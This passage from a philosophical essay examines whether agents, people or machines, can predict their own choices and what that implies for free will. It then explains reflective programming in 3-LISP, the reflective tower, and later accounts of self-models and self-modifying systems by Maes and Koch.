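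Takács gives a version with lamps, adapted from the philosopher Richard Holton. A superintelligent predictor must predict whether a red or a blue lamp will light up at noon. It knows every law of physics and everything about the lamps, and the universe is deterministic. At 11:59 it must record its prediction by pressing a red or a blue button. A simple circuit detects which button it presses and lights the lamp of the other color, so the prediction is wrong either way.

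Rummens and Cuypers (2010) explain such cases by distinguishing between prediction from inside a deterministic universe and prediction from outside it. Let U be the starting state of the universe, P the button the predictor presses and A the lamp that lights up. Since the universe is deterministic, U and the laws fix both:

P = g(U) and A = h(U).

An observer outside the universe can make her own prediction, P\*, and she only has to choose it so that P\* = A. She can always do this, because her prediction is not one of the events that the laws have already fixed. The predictor inside the universe needs P = A, but P and A both already have their values, so it may simply be false that they match. With the lamps, A is always the opposite of P, so the outside observer can say that the predictor will press blue and that the red lamp will light up. (Other set-ups allow a match, and some predictions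 even help to make themselves true.)

Suppose the predictor presses blue whenever it can't find a correct answer. It can then work out that the red lamp will light. In *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability*, Rummens points out that a physical predictor can store a correct prediction in its memory, but cannot reveal it without making it false. So the predictor in the lamp case knows which lamp will light, but has no way of pressing the correct button.

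According to Takács, the philosopher Victor Gijsbers argues that moving the predictor outside the universe does not help if something inside the universe could follow the same procedure. A machine inside could use that procedure to find out what the predictor was going to predict, then do the opposite, even if the prediction were kept secret. Gijsbers concludes that the whole paradox comes from the halting problem.

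Rummens accepts that Gijsbers's example is technically correct but denies that it explains every case, and he seems to be right. The lamp circuit only detects a button, without calculating anything about the predictor, and anyone who knows how the predictor behaves can easily work out the result. Gijsbers's machine is more like the contrary program, which gets the prediction by running the predictor. Rummens also doubts that the idea of an observer outside the universe is clear enough to keep, since nobody has specified what powers she would have. The main point doesn't depend on her, because someone in the next room who knows how the predictor and the circuit work can predict the lamp correctly, as long as her prediction doesn't reach the circuit.

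### Whether this makes room for free will

Takács argues that the paradox removes the greatest obstacle to free will. She assumes that a free action is one that no predictor could calculate in advance, even in theory. Scientific determinism would rule out such actions. But self-prediction is impossible, so she concludes that scientific determinism is false and that a necessary condition for free will is met. She does not claim that the condition is sufficient.

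One argument that people can't predict themselves uses an imaginary man called Peter, whose brain works as mechanically as a computer. A machine that knows everything relevant about his brain calculates what he will decide and shows him the answer on a screen. Reading the screen changes Peter's brain, so the prediction may be out of date. If the machine makes a new prediction that allows for this change, he will read that one too, and his brain will change again.

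This shows only that the prediction could fail. A change in Peter's brain need not change his decision. He may read that he will have tea and then have tea. If the machine has all the relevant information, that includes the fact that Peter will read the screen, so it should look for a prediction that will still be correct after he has read it. We can call such a prediction a fixed point. No fixed point exists if Peter always does the opposite of what he reads, but there will be one if the screen doesn't affect his decision. Takács needs the stronger claim that a physical agent can never predict its own decision, and her example does not support it.

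Takács's conclusion about free will does not follow, even if self-prediction sometimes fails. The lamps and the contrary program show that no predictor inside the world can correctly announce every event in it. But her condition for a free action is that no predictor could calculate that particular action. A friend who says nothing may still correctly predict how Peter will vote. Takács allows this when someone posts a prediction that arrives after the vote.

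Takács also makes the argument easier by defining determinism as predictability. Most people who think determinism threatens free will worry that the past and the laws of nature allow only one future. That worry remains even if some people in that future make wrong predictions. The lamp circuit can't be free merely because it proves a superintelligence's prediction wrong. *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) goes further and denies that the paradox has any implications for determinism or for the predictability of deterministic systems. This seems right about determinism, but the paradox does limit what a predictor can announce to the system it is predicting.

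### What the proofs leave to experiment

Kleene's theorem proves that a finite program can obtain a complete description of its own rules and use it without contradiction. So self-reference alone is not a reason to reject a theory that a mind has such a description. But the theorem only establishes which programs can exist, not which ones a brain or a computer runs. Most programs in everyday use never obtain their own text, although programmers could rewrite any of them to do so. People don't seem to read off their own rules either. The woman who forgets names learned this about herself by noticing how often it happened, which is closer to the answer-or-ask program's record than to Case's robot in front of the mirror.

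## What an agent can believe about a choice it is still making

Peter, who reads a forecast of his own decision on a screen, can make the forecast wrong just by reading it. Few people see such a forecast, but people often have beliefs about what they are about to do. Someone deciding whether to give up smoking usually has some idea of whether she will manage it. She has this idea while she is still deciding, so it may affect what happens.

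### A prediction that the chooser need not accept

The Scottish neuroscientist Donald MacKay (1922–1987) came to this subject through a puzzle about eyesight. Coghill (2023), in *A critical analysis of Donald M. MacKay's contribution to theology and science*, quotes his recollection of presenting it in about 1952 to the Ratio Club, a London discussion group that included Alan Turing. Suppose a woman could look at any part of her own brain through an instrument. Looking at the part that handles vision would change it, so it would have some states that other people could see but she never could. Someone else could describe those states to her. But a description wouldn't help with the part that stores her beliefs, because believing the description would change that part.

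MacKay applied this to choice in a 1960 paper, *On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice*, and in a 1967 lecture, *Freedom of Action in a Mechanistic Universe*. He assumed for the sake of argument that the brain is completely deterministic. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A scientist secretly observes a woman's brain, finds it in state B and calculates that she will choose tea.
2. State B includes everything she believes at that moment, and she does not yet believe that she will choose tea.
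3. If she came to believe the prediction, her brain would no longer be in state B.
4. The scientist's calculation was about a brain in state B, so it would no longer support the prediction.
5. So until she decides, the prediction has no unconditional claim to her assent, although the scientist is right to accept it.

In *Scientific Beliefs about Oneself*, MacKay (1970) explains that a claim is binding on someone in this way if it follows logically from theory and data she accepts, whether she likes it or not. The date of the next eclipse is an example, since nobody's beliefs affect the moon's motion. The prediction of the woman's choice is different, because accepting it would put the data behind it out of date. MacKay concludes that her choice remains open *for her* until she makes it, and that she can be responsible for it even if determinism is true.

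He did not think she could surprise the scientist. He told one critic that she would be deluding herself if she thought she could falsify a prediction the scientist kept secret.

The scientist could also look for a fixed point, a prediction that will be true if the agent believes it. MacKay replied that the agent would be right to believe such a prediction but not wrong to disbelieve it, because it would then be false. In his view, someone is unconditionally bound to accept a claim only if they would be right to believe it and wrong not to.

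The philosopher William Hasker imagined a scientist who predicts both what the woman will choose and that she will believe the prediction. MacKay answered that her disbelief would still make the prediction false, as a matter of logic. Hasker concluded that no prediction could meet MacKay's standard, so saying that none does is uninformative.

Coghill makes a similar objection using his own breakfast as an example. He never has beans with a full English, so if someone who had observed his brain told him he was about to order one without beans, he would believe it and be right. He may even be unable to disbelieve it, and MacKay's test ignores what people are able to believe.

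### The charge of a modal fallacy

Coghill's main criticism concerns the word "inevitable". Let A stand for the woman's choosing tea, and let □ mean "it is necessary that". We then have to distinguish two claims:

□(B → A): necessarily, if her brain is in state B, she chooses tea.

B → □A: if her brain is in state B, she necessarily chooses tea.

Determinism supports only the claim that whenever her brain is in state B, she chooses tea. It does not support the claim that if her brain is ever in state B, she would choose tea in every possible situation, including those in which her brain is in some other state. Confusing the two claims is a modal fallacy. Similarly, nobody can be both a bachelor and married, but a man who is a bachelor could still have got married.

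According to Coghill, MacKay commits this fallacy when he calls the choice inevitable for the scientist but not for the woman. The scientist can conclude only □(B → A), and the woman can accept that too. She can agree that a brain in state B leads to choosing tea, even though her own brain cannot be in state B while she believes that it is.

This criticism seems too harsh. MacKay's definition of unconditional assent covers what follows from data someone has accepted, and he adds that the data themselves have no claim to such assent. The scientist can combine □(B → A) with B and infer A. The woman can't make this inference about her present state, because B would be false if she accepted it. So the two still differ, but in what they can infer rather than in what is necessary.

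Coghill tries to repair the argument by comparing two possible worlds, or complete ways things might go. In one, only the scientist knows about B, and the woman chooses tea. In the other, someone tells her about B, so her brain isn't in state B. Neither A nor its opposite follows from □(B → A) and "not B", so he concludes that both are possible in that world. If so, she has real alternatives even though physical determinism is true.

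This conclusion doesn't follow. When someone tells the woman about B, her brain goes into another state, say C. In a deterministic world, C also leads to only one choice, and a scientist in the next room who observes C can work out what it is. The only reason we can't derive her choice from "not B" is that this description leaves out C. So the repair does not give her more than one physically possible future.

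In *Indeterminacy of a Free Choice*, Fink looks for the openness of a choice in the chooser's own ignorance of what she will choose. Like Strawson, he thinks randomness would not make a choice any freer. An observer's ignorance wouldn't either, since the chooser is no less free when someone else gets better at predicting her. While she is deciding, though, she has to regard more than one option as possible. If she already knew the result, Fink says, we would look for an earlier moment when she decided.

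### Beliefs that make themselves true

In MacKay's argument, believing a prediction undermines the basis for it. In *Epistemic Freedom* (1989), the American philosopher J. David Velleman considered beliefs that help to make themselves true. He holds that people have a standing desire, perhaps unconscious, to know what they are doing as they begin to do it, and that this gives them some motivation to act as they expect to. *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom* (Fernandes, 2016) illustrates Velleman's view with Tamsin, who can't decide whether to go to bed or stay up reading. If she comes to believe that she will do one of these, the extra motivation may be enough to make her do it.

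Velleman holds that a decision just is a belief of this kind, which the person knows will make itself true. In *Free Will XV*, Holton points out a strange consequence: Tamsin can choose between contradictory predictions, and whichever one she affirms will be right.

In Velleman's own example, adapted from Elizabeth Anscombe, a doctor tells a patient where the nurse will take him, and the nurse does whatever the doctor says. Even if all the evidence shows that the patient will end up in the operating theatre, the doctor could say "back to the ward" and be right. Velleman thinks that we have the same freedom to contradict the evidence when we predict our own actions, and that we mistake it for a power to bring about different futures from the same past. This freedom has limits. If Tamsin has evidence that someone has glued her to her armchair, she can't count on going to bed just because she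 believes she will.

Fernandes objects that someone can be justified in holding a belief once she has it, even if she wasn't justified in forming it. For example, Carlo always gets the Christmas present he expects, because his mother, Tamsin, finds out what he expects and buys it. Any belief he formed about his present, within reason, would turn out to be true. But before he forms one, he has no evidence that he will get a toy bear rather than something else, so simply choosing to believe he will get the bear would be wishful thinking.

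She also describes Raamy, a man so stubborn that he would swim into a river full of crocodiles if he believed he was going to. But he is too afraid of crocodiles to form this belief, and he doesn't feel free to swim there. Velleman's account therefore seems to require that people can form either belief at will, or at least appear to be able to, which is very close to the freedom he set out to explain.

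Fernandes prefers accounts based on ignorance, which she develops from the work of Isaac Levi and Tomis Kapitan. On these accounts, Tamsin appears free partly because her evidence leaves open what she will decide. Velleman thinks that if someone reliable told Tamsin she would go to bed, and she believed it, she could still sensibly deliberate about whether to go. An ignorance account implies that she could not.

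Levi goes further and argues that someone who is deliberating has no degree of confidence in what she will decide. We usually measure confidence by offering bets, but a bet that pays Tamsin £50 if she stays up gives her a new reason to stay up. Fernandes replies that this shows only that bets are a bad way to measure her confidence.

These objections are about whether the beliefs are justified and whether they explain our sense of freedom. They don't show that the beliefs have no effect. If Carlo convinces himself that he is getting a bear, he gets one, whether or not his belief was justified.

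### Deciding as a declaration

Velleman holds that Tamsin's belief about what she will do helps to cause the action. The philosopher Jenann Ismael connects belief and decision even more closely. In her view, Tamsin believes that she *decides* to go to bed, and having that belief is the decision. Similarly, someone who says "I promise" makes a promise by saying so, and earlier evidence that she would never promise cannot make her words false.

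In *On Being Someone*, Ismael (2014) compares a person making up her mind to a jury. Before the verdict, each juror has an opinion, but the jury as a whole has none. When the jury's spokesperson says "we find him guilty", her announcement creates the verdict rather than reporting one that already exists. Jurors also take straw votes, and some change their minds when they see which way the others are leaning. So the jury's information about its own state affects its verdict.

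Ismael distinguishes self-organising systems, such as termite colonies, from self-governing ones. Termites produce order without central control because each one responds to what the others do. A self-governing system brings information together, weighs competing demands and uses the result to guide its parts. The human heartbeat is self-organised, but Ismael thinks some human behaviour is self-governed. She thinks the "I" that decides is the point of view that self-government creates, not a spokesperson inside the head. Looking for it among the neurons would be like expecting to meet a corporation in its headquarters. She admits that nobody fully understands how the brain governs itself.

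A declaration can settle what someone has decided, but not always what she will do. Tamsin may decide to go to bed and still be reading at two in the morning. Ismael allows for this by comparing people who don't carry out their decisions to countries with ineffective governments. The difference between deciding and doing matters most for difficult plans. In *Belief and Difficult Action*, Marušić (2012) asks what someone who decides to quit smoking should believe about whether she will smoke again, given evidence that quitting is difficult.

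### How many forecasts can be correct

We can make this question more precise with some invented numbers. Let p be a woman's confidence that she will carry out her plan to quit, and suppose that her actual chance of doing so is

0.2 + 0.6p.

She then has a 20% chance if she has no confidence and an 80% chance if she is certain she will succeed.

Suppose she begins with a confidence of 0.9, so her chance is 0.2 + 0.54 = 0.74. A friend who knows the formula tells her this, and she lowers her confidence to 0.74. Her chance is now 0.644. If she adopts that figure, her chance falls to 0.586, and so on. Each figure is correct for the confidence she had when her friend calculated it, but accepting it makes it wrong.

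The figures settle at 0.5. To find this fixed point, we look for a confidence that equals the chance it produces:

p = 0.2 + 0.6p, so 0.4p = 0.2 and p = 0.5.

Each correction cuts the gap between her confidence and 0.5 by 40%. If she had started at 0.1, her confidence would have risen towards 0.5 instead.

Her confidence strongly affects what happens, but only one level of confidence is accurate, so she lacks the freedom Velleman describes to be right whatever she believes. Velleman's doctor has that freedom, because each of several forecasts would come true if the doctor made it. Someone who always does the opposite of a yes-or-no forecast, like the program that contradicts its predictor, has no fixed point.

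A person whose every forecast about her own action is wrong is harder to construct if forecasts can be percentages. As long as her chance of acting changes smoothly with her confidence that she will act, at least one forecast must be correct. On a graph of chance against confidence, an unbroken curve from one side to the other has to touch the diagonal where the two are equal. For example, if a contrary woman's chance of quitting is 1 − p when her confidence that she will quit is p, her forecast is correct at the fixed point p = 0.5. For every forecast to be wrong, her chance would have to jump at some level of confidence.

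The example of the woman with the original formula also shows that MacKay's reply about fixed points is only partly right. If her friend tells her that her chance is 50% and she accepts this, she will be correct. If she rejects it and keeps her confidence of 0.9, her chance will be 74%, so she will be right that it isn't 50%. She can therefore reject the forecast without error, as MacKay said, but any other figure she adopts will be wrong.

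She may not care much about being accurate. She is 24 percentage points more likely to quit with a confidence of 0.9 than with the accurate figure of 0.5, so her friend's corrections, which made her beliefs more accurate, also made her less likely to quit. This is part of why Marušić's question is difficult.

### What the robot has to leave open

McDermott argues that a machine which uses a model of itself to choose its actions must treat its next decision as still open. In his example, a robot beside a bomb looks for a way out because its model predicts damage. An accurate model of what causes the robot's behaviour would therefore have to include the model's own predictions.

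Simulating itself on a faster processor would not help the robot, for the same reason that reading its own program did not. It can conclude at most that it will be destroyed if it stays and will survive if it rolls away, which is enough to make it roll away. McDermott infers that the robot must treat itself as exempt from causal laws when it predicts its own decisions, although it can treat the bomb as an ordinary object.

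His design also implies that forecasts could endanger the robot. Suppose an engineer tells the robot that it will roll away, and it replaces the current plan in its model with this forecast. The model now predicts that the robot will survive, so the robot never looks for a way out, and the bomb destroys it. If she tells it that it will stay, the model predicts damage, so the robot finds a better plan and leaves. Both forecasts are wrong, so the robot has no fixed point, even though it isn't trying to defy the forecasts.

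An agent that took the forecast "you will stay" as a settled fact would reject every plan that involved moving, because such plans would contradict its model. It would stay where it was, and the forecast would be correct.

McDermott describes something similar in people. An alcoholic may think that he has decided to drink on every previous morning, that he will decide the same today, and that he might as well have a drink now. He now believes that the decision doesn't depend on his deliberation, and believing this helps to make it true. Someone who falls out of an aeroplane without a parachute would be right to think that deliberating about whether to go up or down is useless, because she will fall whatever she decides.

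McDermott overstates the problem when he says that a complete self-model would be incoherent. Kleene's theorem shows that a program can obtain its whole text, but a robot can't finish predicting its decision before it decides. It therefore has to leave its next action blank until it has compared the options, but it can still believe that its decision has a cause. McDermott says that a robot might believe that everything it does has a cause and still need reasons for its choices.

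### Whether this explains only the feeling

McDermott defines free will as making decisions with a causal model in which the system's symbol for itself is exempt from causality. He considers the objection that this equates having free will with believing in it, which would be like saying that anyone who thinks he is God is divine. He replies that the belief in question is about causal laws, not free will. His definition is therefore not circular, but a critic can still say that he has explained only why people make a mistake.

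*The Ultimate Source*, by the AI and rationality writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives a similar explanation but denies that the feeling of freedom is a mistake. In its example, a man outside a burning orphanage agonises over whether to run in. According to Yudkowsky, the man feels free because he doesn't yet know what he will decide and because his planning treats both options as reachable, meaning that he could take either one if he wanted to. He might not feel free if he were in jail, or if one option were so compelling that he never felt uncertain. Yudkowsky therefore takes the feeling as a sign that both conditions hold, and they usually do.

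The feeling would be misleading if we took it to mean that the man is the ultimate source of his actions. Yudkowsky, like Strawson, thinks that is impossible. He also explains why people interpret the feeling this way. When the man considers his pity, his fear and his upbringing one at a time, none of them seems strong enough to force the decision. He concludes that something else must have made the decision, and overlooks the possibility that the three settled it together.

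Fernandes points out that accounts like these could explain either real freedom or a mistaken appearance of it. *Architects of Our Own Experience* (Evans, 2024) describes, and then argues against, the underlying worry that nothing is at stake when we deliberate because we were always going to deliberate and choose exactly as we do. If that worry is right, our sense that the choice is open might be like Huxley's steam whistle, an effect of the decision that contributes nothing to it.

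One reply is that treating the choice as open helps produce the decision. We can test this by changing the robot's model. If an engineer marks rolling away as impossible, the robot never considers it and the bomb destroys it. If she instead enters "roll away" in the model's blank for its next action, the bomb still destroys it, as we have seen. So it matters that the robot treats the options as reachable and the decision as not yet made.

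But suppose the robot also believes that nothing causes its decisions, and she deletes that belief. The robot still compares staying with leaving and still rolls out of the room. The reply therefore works for the beliefs that the robot uses to compare its options, but not for the belief that its choice is uncaused. People who think free will requires an uncaused choice can fairly say that these accounts explain only why we seem to have free will.

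Nor does the test show that the *feeling* of freedom has any effect, since the robot need not feel anything.

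## Programs built to inspect and change their own running

Kleene's theorem guarantees that a program can obtain its own text, but the text doesn't contain information about what is happening while the program runs. In his 1982 doctoral thesis, the computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith designed 3-LISP, a programming language in which a running program can obtain information about its own run and change what happens next.

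According to Smith (1984), in *Reflection and Semantics in Lisp*, a program needs an account of itself in order to reason about itself, and something has to tie that account to the program. Otherwise the account would be as useless as a drunk's lecture on the evils of drink when he doesn't realise that he is one of the people he is talking about. The program also needs a vantage point far enough from its own workings to have them in view, but close enough to see the details.

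Smith points out that self-reference in mathematics involves no causation, because mathematical systems don't run. A program that reasons about itself needs causation in both directions between what it does and its description of itself. Suppose a woman capsizes her canoe in rapids and swims ashore to work out what went wrong. She needs to know what she was doing when the canoe tipped over, which a general description of herself wouldn't include. Her conclusions then have to change the way she paddles.

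### One call, step by step

3-LISP is a version of Lisp, a family of languages in which programs have the same form as the data they work on. An interpreter runs a Lisp program by reading its text piece by piece, and keeps track of three things as it does so: the expression it is processing, the environment (a list of the variables and their current values) and the continuation (what to do with the result). In most languages, a program can't access all three. In 3-LISP, a programmer can write a reflective procedure, which receives all three and can change them.

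The computer scientist Pattie Maes, in *Computational reflection*, has a small example for languages of this kind. A program has to divide x by y, but y may not have a value yet. We can call her reflective procedure VALUE-OR-ONE, so that in ordinary notation the program is

x ÷ VALUE-OR-ONE(y).

Suppose that x is 36 and y has no value. The run then goes roughly as follows:

1. The interpreter starts on the division, looks up x in the environment and gets 36.
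2. It comes to VALUE-OR-ONE(y) and finds that VALUE-OR-ONE is a reflective procedure. If this were an ordinary procedure, the interpreter would try to work out y first, and the program would stop with an error. Because the procedure is reflective, the interpreter leaves y alone.
3. The interpreter runs the procedure as if it were part of the interpreter itself. It hands over the expression "y", the environment "x = 36" and the continuation "divide 36 by the result and carry on".
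4. The procedure searches the environment for y and doesn't find it. It sets y to 1 and passes 1 to the continuation.
5. The interpreter resumes the division and gets 36.

If y had been 12, the procedure would have found it in step 4 and passed on 12, and the answer would have been 3. The program's information about its own variables therefore affects its output.

A reflective procedure can also discard the continuation, which is everything that was due to happen next. Des Rivières and Smith (1984), in *The Implementation of Procedurally Reflective Languages*, define a procedure called QUIT that does this and returns the word DONE. If a user types "2 + QUIT", the addition never happens, because adding the 2 was part of the continuation.

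The reflective procedure is part of what the programmer wrote, and the interpreter follows a fixed rule when it reaches such a procedure. The program hasn't stepped outside itself to change its own course, though it may look that way. Smith, in passing, calls the inner process that reads a program a kind of "homunculus", which computer scientists usually call an interpreter. In 3-LISP, this homunculus is itself a short program that users can read and add to.

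### An infinite tower with finitely many levels

A reflective procedure runs as part of the interpreter and may call another reflective procedure. That second procedure needs the expression, environment and continuation of the interpreter's own run, which only something running the interpreter can supply. In 3-LISP, this is another copy of the interpreter, which needs a third copy to run it, and so on without end. In an earlier version of the paper, des Rivières (1983) notes that designers could write the interpreter in a different language, but then programs could not inspect how the interpreter itself was running.

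Des Rivières and Smith number the levels, with the user's program at level 0, the interpreter that runs it at level 1, the interpreter that runs that one at level 2, and so on. The system shows users the number of the level that is reading their commands. A user who types QUIT at level 1 ends that interpreter and moves to level 2. If she types it again, she moves to level 3.

Ordinary computers have towers too, but short ones. A Lisp program may run on an interpreter in machine language, which in turn may run on microcode, the instructions built into the processor. Unlike an infinite tower, such a tower has a last program. Des Rivières (1984) notes in a summary of the same work that the hardware runs this last program, so no other program has to.

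Des Rivières and Smith made the tower finite by noticing that almost every level does the same work. Level 1 processes the user's program, which could be anything. If that program has no reflective procedures of its own, level 2 and every level above it process only the interpreter's standard code. They call such levels "boring". A program's degree of introspection is the number of the highest level that isn't boring, so an ordinary program has degree 1.

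The division program has degree 2. VALUE-OR-ONE runs at level 1, alongside the interpreter's standard code, so level 2 has to process more than that standard code. If VALUE-OR-ONE called another reflective procedure, that procedure would run at level 2, and the program would have degree 3.

Suppose we have an ordinary processor, G, that can run any program of degree 1. Engineers know how to build one, because 3-LISP without user-defined reflective procedures is a fairly conventional language. If a user's program has degree n, then the interpreter running it is a program of degree n − 1, since everything above the interpreter is one level closer to it than to the user's program. Each copy of the interpreter that we put between the user's program and G therefore lowers the degree that G has to handle by one. To get from n down to 1 takes n − 1 copies:

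| Degree | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | user's program | G | | |
| 2 | user's program | interpreter | G | |
| 3 | user's program | interpreter | interpreter | G |

Usually nobody knows a program's degree before running it. G can start by running the program directly. If it reaches a reflective procedure that it can't handle, it starts again with one more copy of the interpreter in between, repeating until there are enough copies. It can record input and output so that the user doesn't have to enter everything again. This works for every program with a finite degree. A program whose reflective procedures keep calling further reflective procedures forever has no finite degree and never finishes, but ordinary programs can also run forever.

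Des Rivières and Smith describe a way to add a level in the middle of a run, which avoids the waste of starting again. G computes the state the missing interpreter would be in had it been running from the start, and continues from that state. G already has the user's expression, environment and continuation, so it only has to construct the new interpreter's own continuation. If no user code has run at that level before, this continuation is always roughly "print the result and read the next command", whatever the user's program has been doing.

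G also drops levels that have become boring, because each extra layer of interpretation can make a program many times slower. It has to save the state of any level it drops, since a user may have left something there that takes effect later.

Simple self-inspection doesn't require a tower. In *The Mystery of the Tower Revealed*, Wand and Friedman (1988) recall their earlier work, in which programs could inspect and alter their own expression, environment and continuation without one. In that design, a procedure like QUIT would end the whole computation, while in a tower its result goes to the interpreter above. They also object that some accounts of the tower explain reflection by using reflection. Their account uses ordinary mathematics and represents all the higher interpreters by a single function, which produces the next one only when the program needs it.

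### How far this answers the regress of awareness

Taken literally, the infinite tower is a vicious regress. The user's program can't run until level 1 runs it, and level 1 can't run until level 2 runs it, so nothing would ever run. G ends the series because it runs on hardware and needs no further interpreter. Rosenthal similarly ends the regress of awareness with a thought that the person isn't aware of having.

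Self-inspection in 3-LISP also resembles Ryle's account of knowing what one is doing, which he thought was mostly being ready to say so. A 3-LISP program can inspect its own run, and inspect that inspection, to any finite depth, but the computer only has to provide the levels the program uses.

However, an interpreter need not be aware of anything, and it doesn't make a program conscious by running it. An interpreter also causes the program below it to run, whereas on Rosenthal's theory the thought that one is seeing blue is about the seeing and doesn't produce it.

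Carrying the solution over raises a further difficulty. Des Rivières and Smith can leave out the boring levels because the program behaves exactly the same without them, which is all they require of a correct implementation. Someone who believes that every awareness must itself be conscious would not accept this reason, because a missing awareness would still be missing even if the person behaved the same. So 3-LISP can't refute this belief, but it does show that a system can examine its own running, and its examination of that, without having infinitely many working parts.

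The way G replaces the upper levels also affects what a program can find out about itself. The *3-LISP Reference Manual* (1982) says that the interpreter's program doesn't show how 3-LISP is finite, and gives a separate program that does. A 3-LISP program that went up the tower to find out what was running it would find another interpreter at every level it reached. It might wrongly conclude that there were infinitely many, even though its description of itself was good enough for it to change how it ran.

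### Self-models that match the system

Maes defines a reflective system as one that reasons about itself in a causally connected way. A system is causally connected to something it represents if a change in either causes a matching change in the other. Her example is a program that steers a robot's arm and stores the arm's position. If someone pushes the arm, the stored position changes, and if the program changes the stored position, the arm moves. When a system represents aspects of itself in this way, Maes says, the representation is always accurate and the system's behavior always matches it.

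The answer-or-ask program's record isn't causally connected in Maes's sense if we take it as a model of the program's accuracy. If an engineer changes the record to 80%, the program will answer questions it would have asked for help with, but it won't get any better at them. The record can also be too low after an unlucky start. People's models of themselves often lack causal connection too, since people don't become patient just by believing that they are. So a self-model can influence behaviour without causal connection, but it needs causal connection to stay correct and to have exactly the effect it describes.

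3-LISP meets the requirement because the interpreter description that a user's program can inspect is also what runs that program, so the two cannot differ. Maes calls this procedural reflection. She adds that such languages need a second interpreter, written in another language, to do the work of the infinite tower. In 3-LISP this interpreter is G, and the designers have to guarantee that its behavior matches the description, so the accuracy of the self-model depends on their work.

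Maes contrasts this with declarative reflection, in which the self-model is a set of statements about the system, such as that it must finish within a certain time. The interpreter then has to find a way to make the statements true. She thought the extent to which such systems could be built was still an open question.

### Drawing a conclusion from ignorance

Maes thinks that programmers had been using reflection for years in improvised ways. One of her examples is from MYCIN, a medical expert system that applied rules to facts about a patient. Under one rule, if it was not known whether any factors interfered with the patient's bleeding, MYCIN concluded that there were definitely none.

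This rule draws a conclusion about the patient from a premise about the program's own knowledge. If another rule has already found an interfering factor, the premise is false and the rule doesn't apply. People reason like this when they say, "If the meeting had been cancelled, I would have heard," which is sensible only if they probably would have heard. Likewise, the program's lack of knowledge is good evidence about the patient only if its other rules would usually find such factors, so "definite" seems too strong.

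MYCIN also has to apply this rule last. If it applied the rule first, it would always lack the relevant information and so would always conclude that nothing interfered with the bleeding. The software that ran MYCIN's rules could in principle take them in any order, so its designers added special code to put rules of this kind last. Maes complains that this code was obscure, and she wanted languages that would let programmers write such instructions explicitly.

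In another of Maes's examples, a program searches a family tree, going from each node to its parent until it finds one with a certain attribute. If someone has accidentally made the tree circular, the search will loop, using more memory at each step. Maes shows how to add a procedure that takes over when memory runs out and checks whether the path from the starting node returns to a node it has already passed. If it does, the program stops and reports the error; otherwise the tree is merely large, and the program continues with more memory. An event in the program's own run, running out of memory, thus leads it to check the tree for an error.

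Maes warns that reflection makes programs harder to understand. Some of the control passes from the programmer to the system, which may change the program or the interpreter as it runs. The program's original text may then no longer show what the system will do.

### What a self-model leaves out

A program can use its self-model to change only what the model describes. Maes illustrates this with three descriptions of a Lisp interpreter. The shortest is just "evaluate this expression", so a program that has it can add something before or after the evaluation but can't change how the evaluation works. A longer one shows what the interpreter does with each kind of expression, which lets a program change, for example, the way procedures look up their variables. The third describes the interpreter in terms of registers and memory addresses, which is useful for saving time or space but hides the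 interpreter's recursive structure. 3-LISP's own description covers variables and the order in which things happen, but des Rivières and Smith deliberately left out error handling, data storage, and input and output.

Maes also mentions two limits on every reflective system. One is that a self-model is never complete, because no representation contains complete information about the thing it represents. This is consistent with Kleene's theorem, which gives a program its complete text, because a running system also has properties that are not in its text, such as the temperature of the chip.

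The other limit is that a system can't change everything about itself and still run, so it must have some core that it can't inspect and change. In 3-LISP, a user can write an interpreter to replace the standard one, but G ultimately has to run it. G does the same kind of work for a program that has no self-model, and it doesn't need to understand a self-model to run a program that uses one, so its role gives little reason to think that this core is a hidden self.

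### Whether the self-model helps to choose the change

The designers of 3-LISP know that its self-model affects what it does because they built the connection. Nobody has a comparable design to consult for a brain, and the same is largely true of trained networks. *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* (Koch, 2026) offers a way to classify systems whose workings are less clear.

Koch distinguishes three ways a self-model and a change can be related. In a blind modification, a system changes itself without representing what it is changing, as some learning systems do when they adjust their own connections by a fixed formula. A system can also represent a part of itself that it can't control. For example, a man may learn about his neurons from a scan but be unable to change them directly. In the third case, the representation helps to select the change or carry it out, as when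 someone describes her own strategy to herself, sees what is wrong with it and adopts another. Koch calls only this third kind reflexive, and he says it doesn't show that the system has any experience.

Changes also differ in depth. A system may change a local rule, a rule that controls other rules, or the standard by which it judges changes. Suppose the answer-or-ask program always asks for help with a new subject until it has given twenty practice answers, and it can raise this limit. It might add one to the limit after every mistake. Or it might record how often it goes wrong soon after reaching the limit and use that record to choose a better one. Both versions change a control rule, but only the second uses information about how well the rule works.

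If the program changed how many points it loses for a wrong answer, it would be changing its standard. Koch knows of no uncontroversial case of an artificial system doing this by itself. He also argues that a system must hold some standard fixed while it judges a change, although it may revise that standard later. So what stays fixed can vary over time, unlike Maes's core, which the system can never change.

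Koch proposes two tests but reports no experiments with them. One would give the system new tasks to find out what has changed. If only a local rule has changed, the system should respond differently to what it has learned but go on learning in much the same way. If a control rule or the learning procedure has changed, the system should learn differently across several tasks. For example, if only the program's geography record has changed, it will still need twenty practice answers when it starts on history, but if it has raised its limit to thirty, it will need thirty in history too.

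The other test is whether the self-model affects what the system does. Koch says that researchers should measure separately what the system represents about its own functioning, what it can change by itself, and whether the representation plays a causal role in the change. What a person says about herself doesn't establish that causal role, and neither does information that a researcher can read out of a network's activity. An engineer's access to a program's code doesn't establish it either, because the program itself may not have that access.

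For the answer-or-ask program, an engineer could alter only its record of mistakes made soon after the limit. If the program then chooses a different limit, the record helped to select the change, but if it chooses the same limit whatever figure is recorded, the record has no effect on the choice. This test applies Woodward's idea of an intervention to how a program changes its rules, as well as to what it does next. The test is easy here because the record is a single figure in a known place. In a brain or a trained network, it may be hard to find the representation and even harder to change it without affecting anything else.

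Whether a system has modified *itself* also depends on where we draw its boundary. If an outside procedure trains a network by adjusting its connections, the network hasn't modified itself, but the larger system that includes both the network and the procedure has. Koch accepts both descriptions, but he insists that a wider boundary doesn't give the network alone an ability it lacked. Researchers therefore have to say which system they mean and keep to it.

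We can also draw the system's boundary in two places for the program that divided 36 by a missing number. If the system is only what runs at level 0, something outside it supplied the 1, because VALUE-OR-ONE ran at the interpreter's level. If the system includes the interpreter, it supplied the 1 itself. The critic who said that self-awareness must either do nothing or be the work of an outsider assumed that only one boundary was possible. With the narrower boundary, the outsider is just another part of the same computer, and the answer is 36 either way.

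## Experiments on how people's self-monitoring affects their decisions

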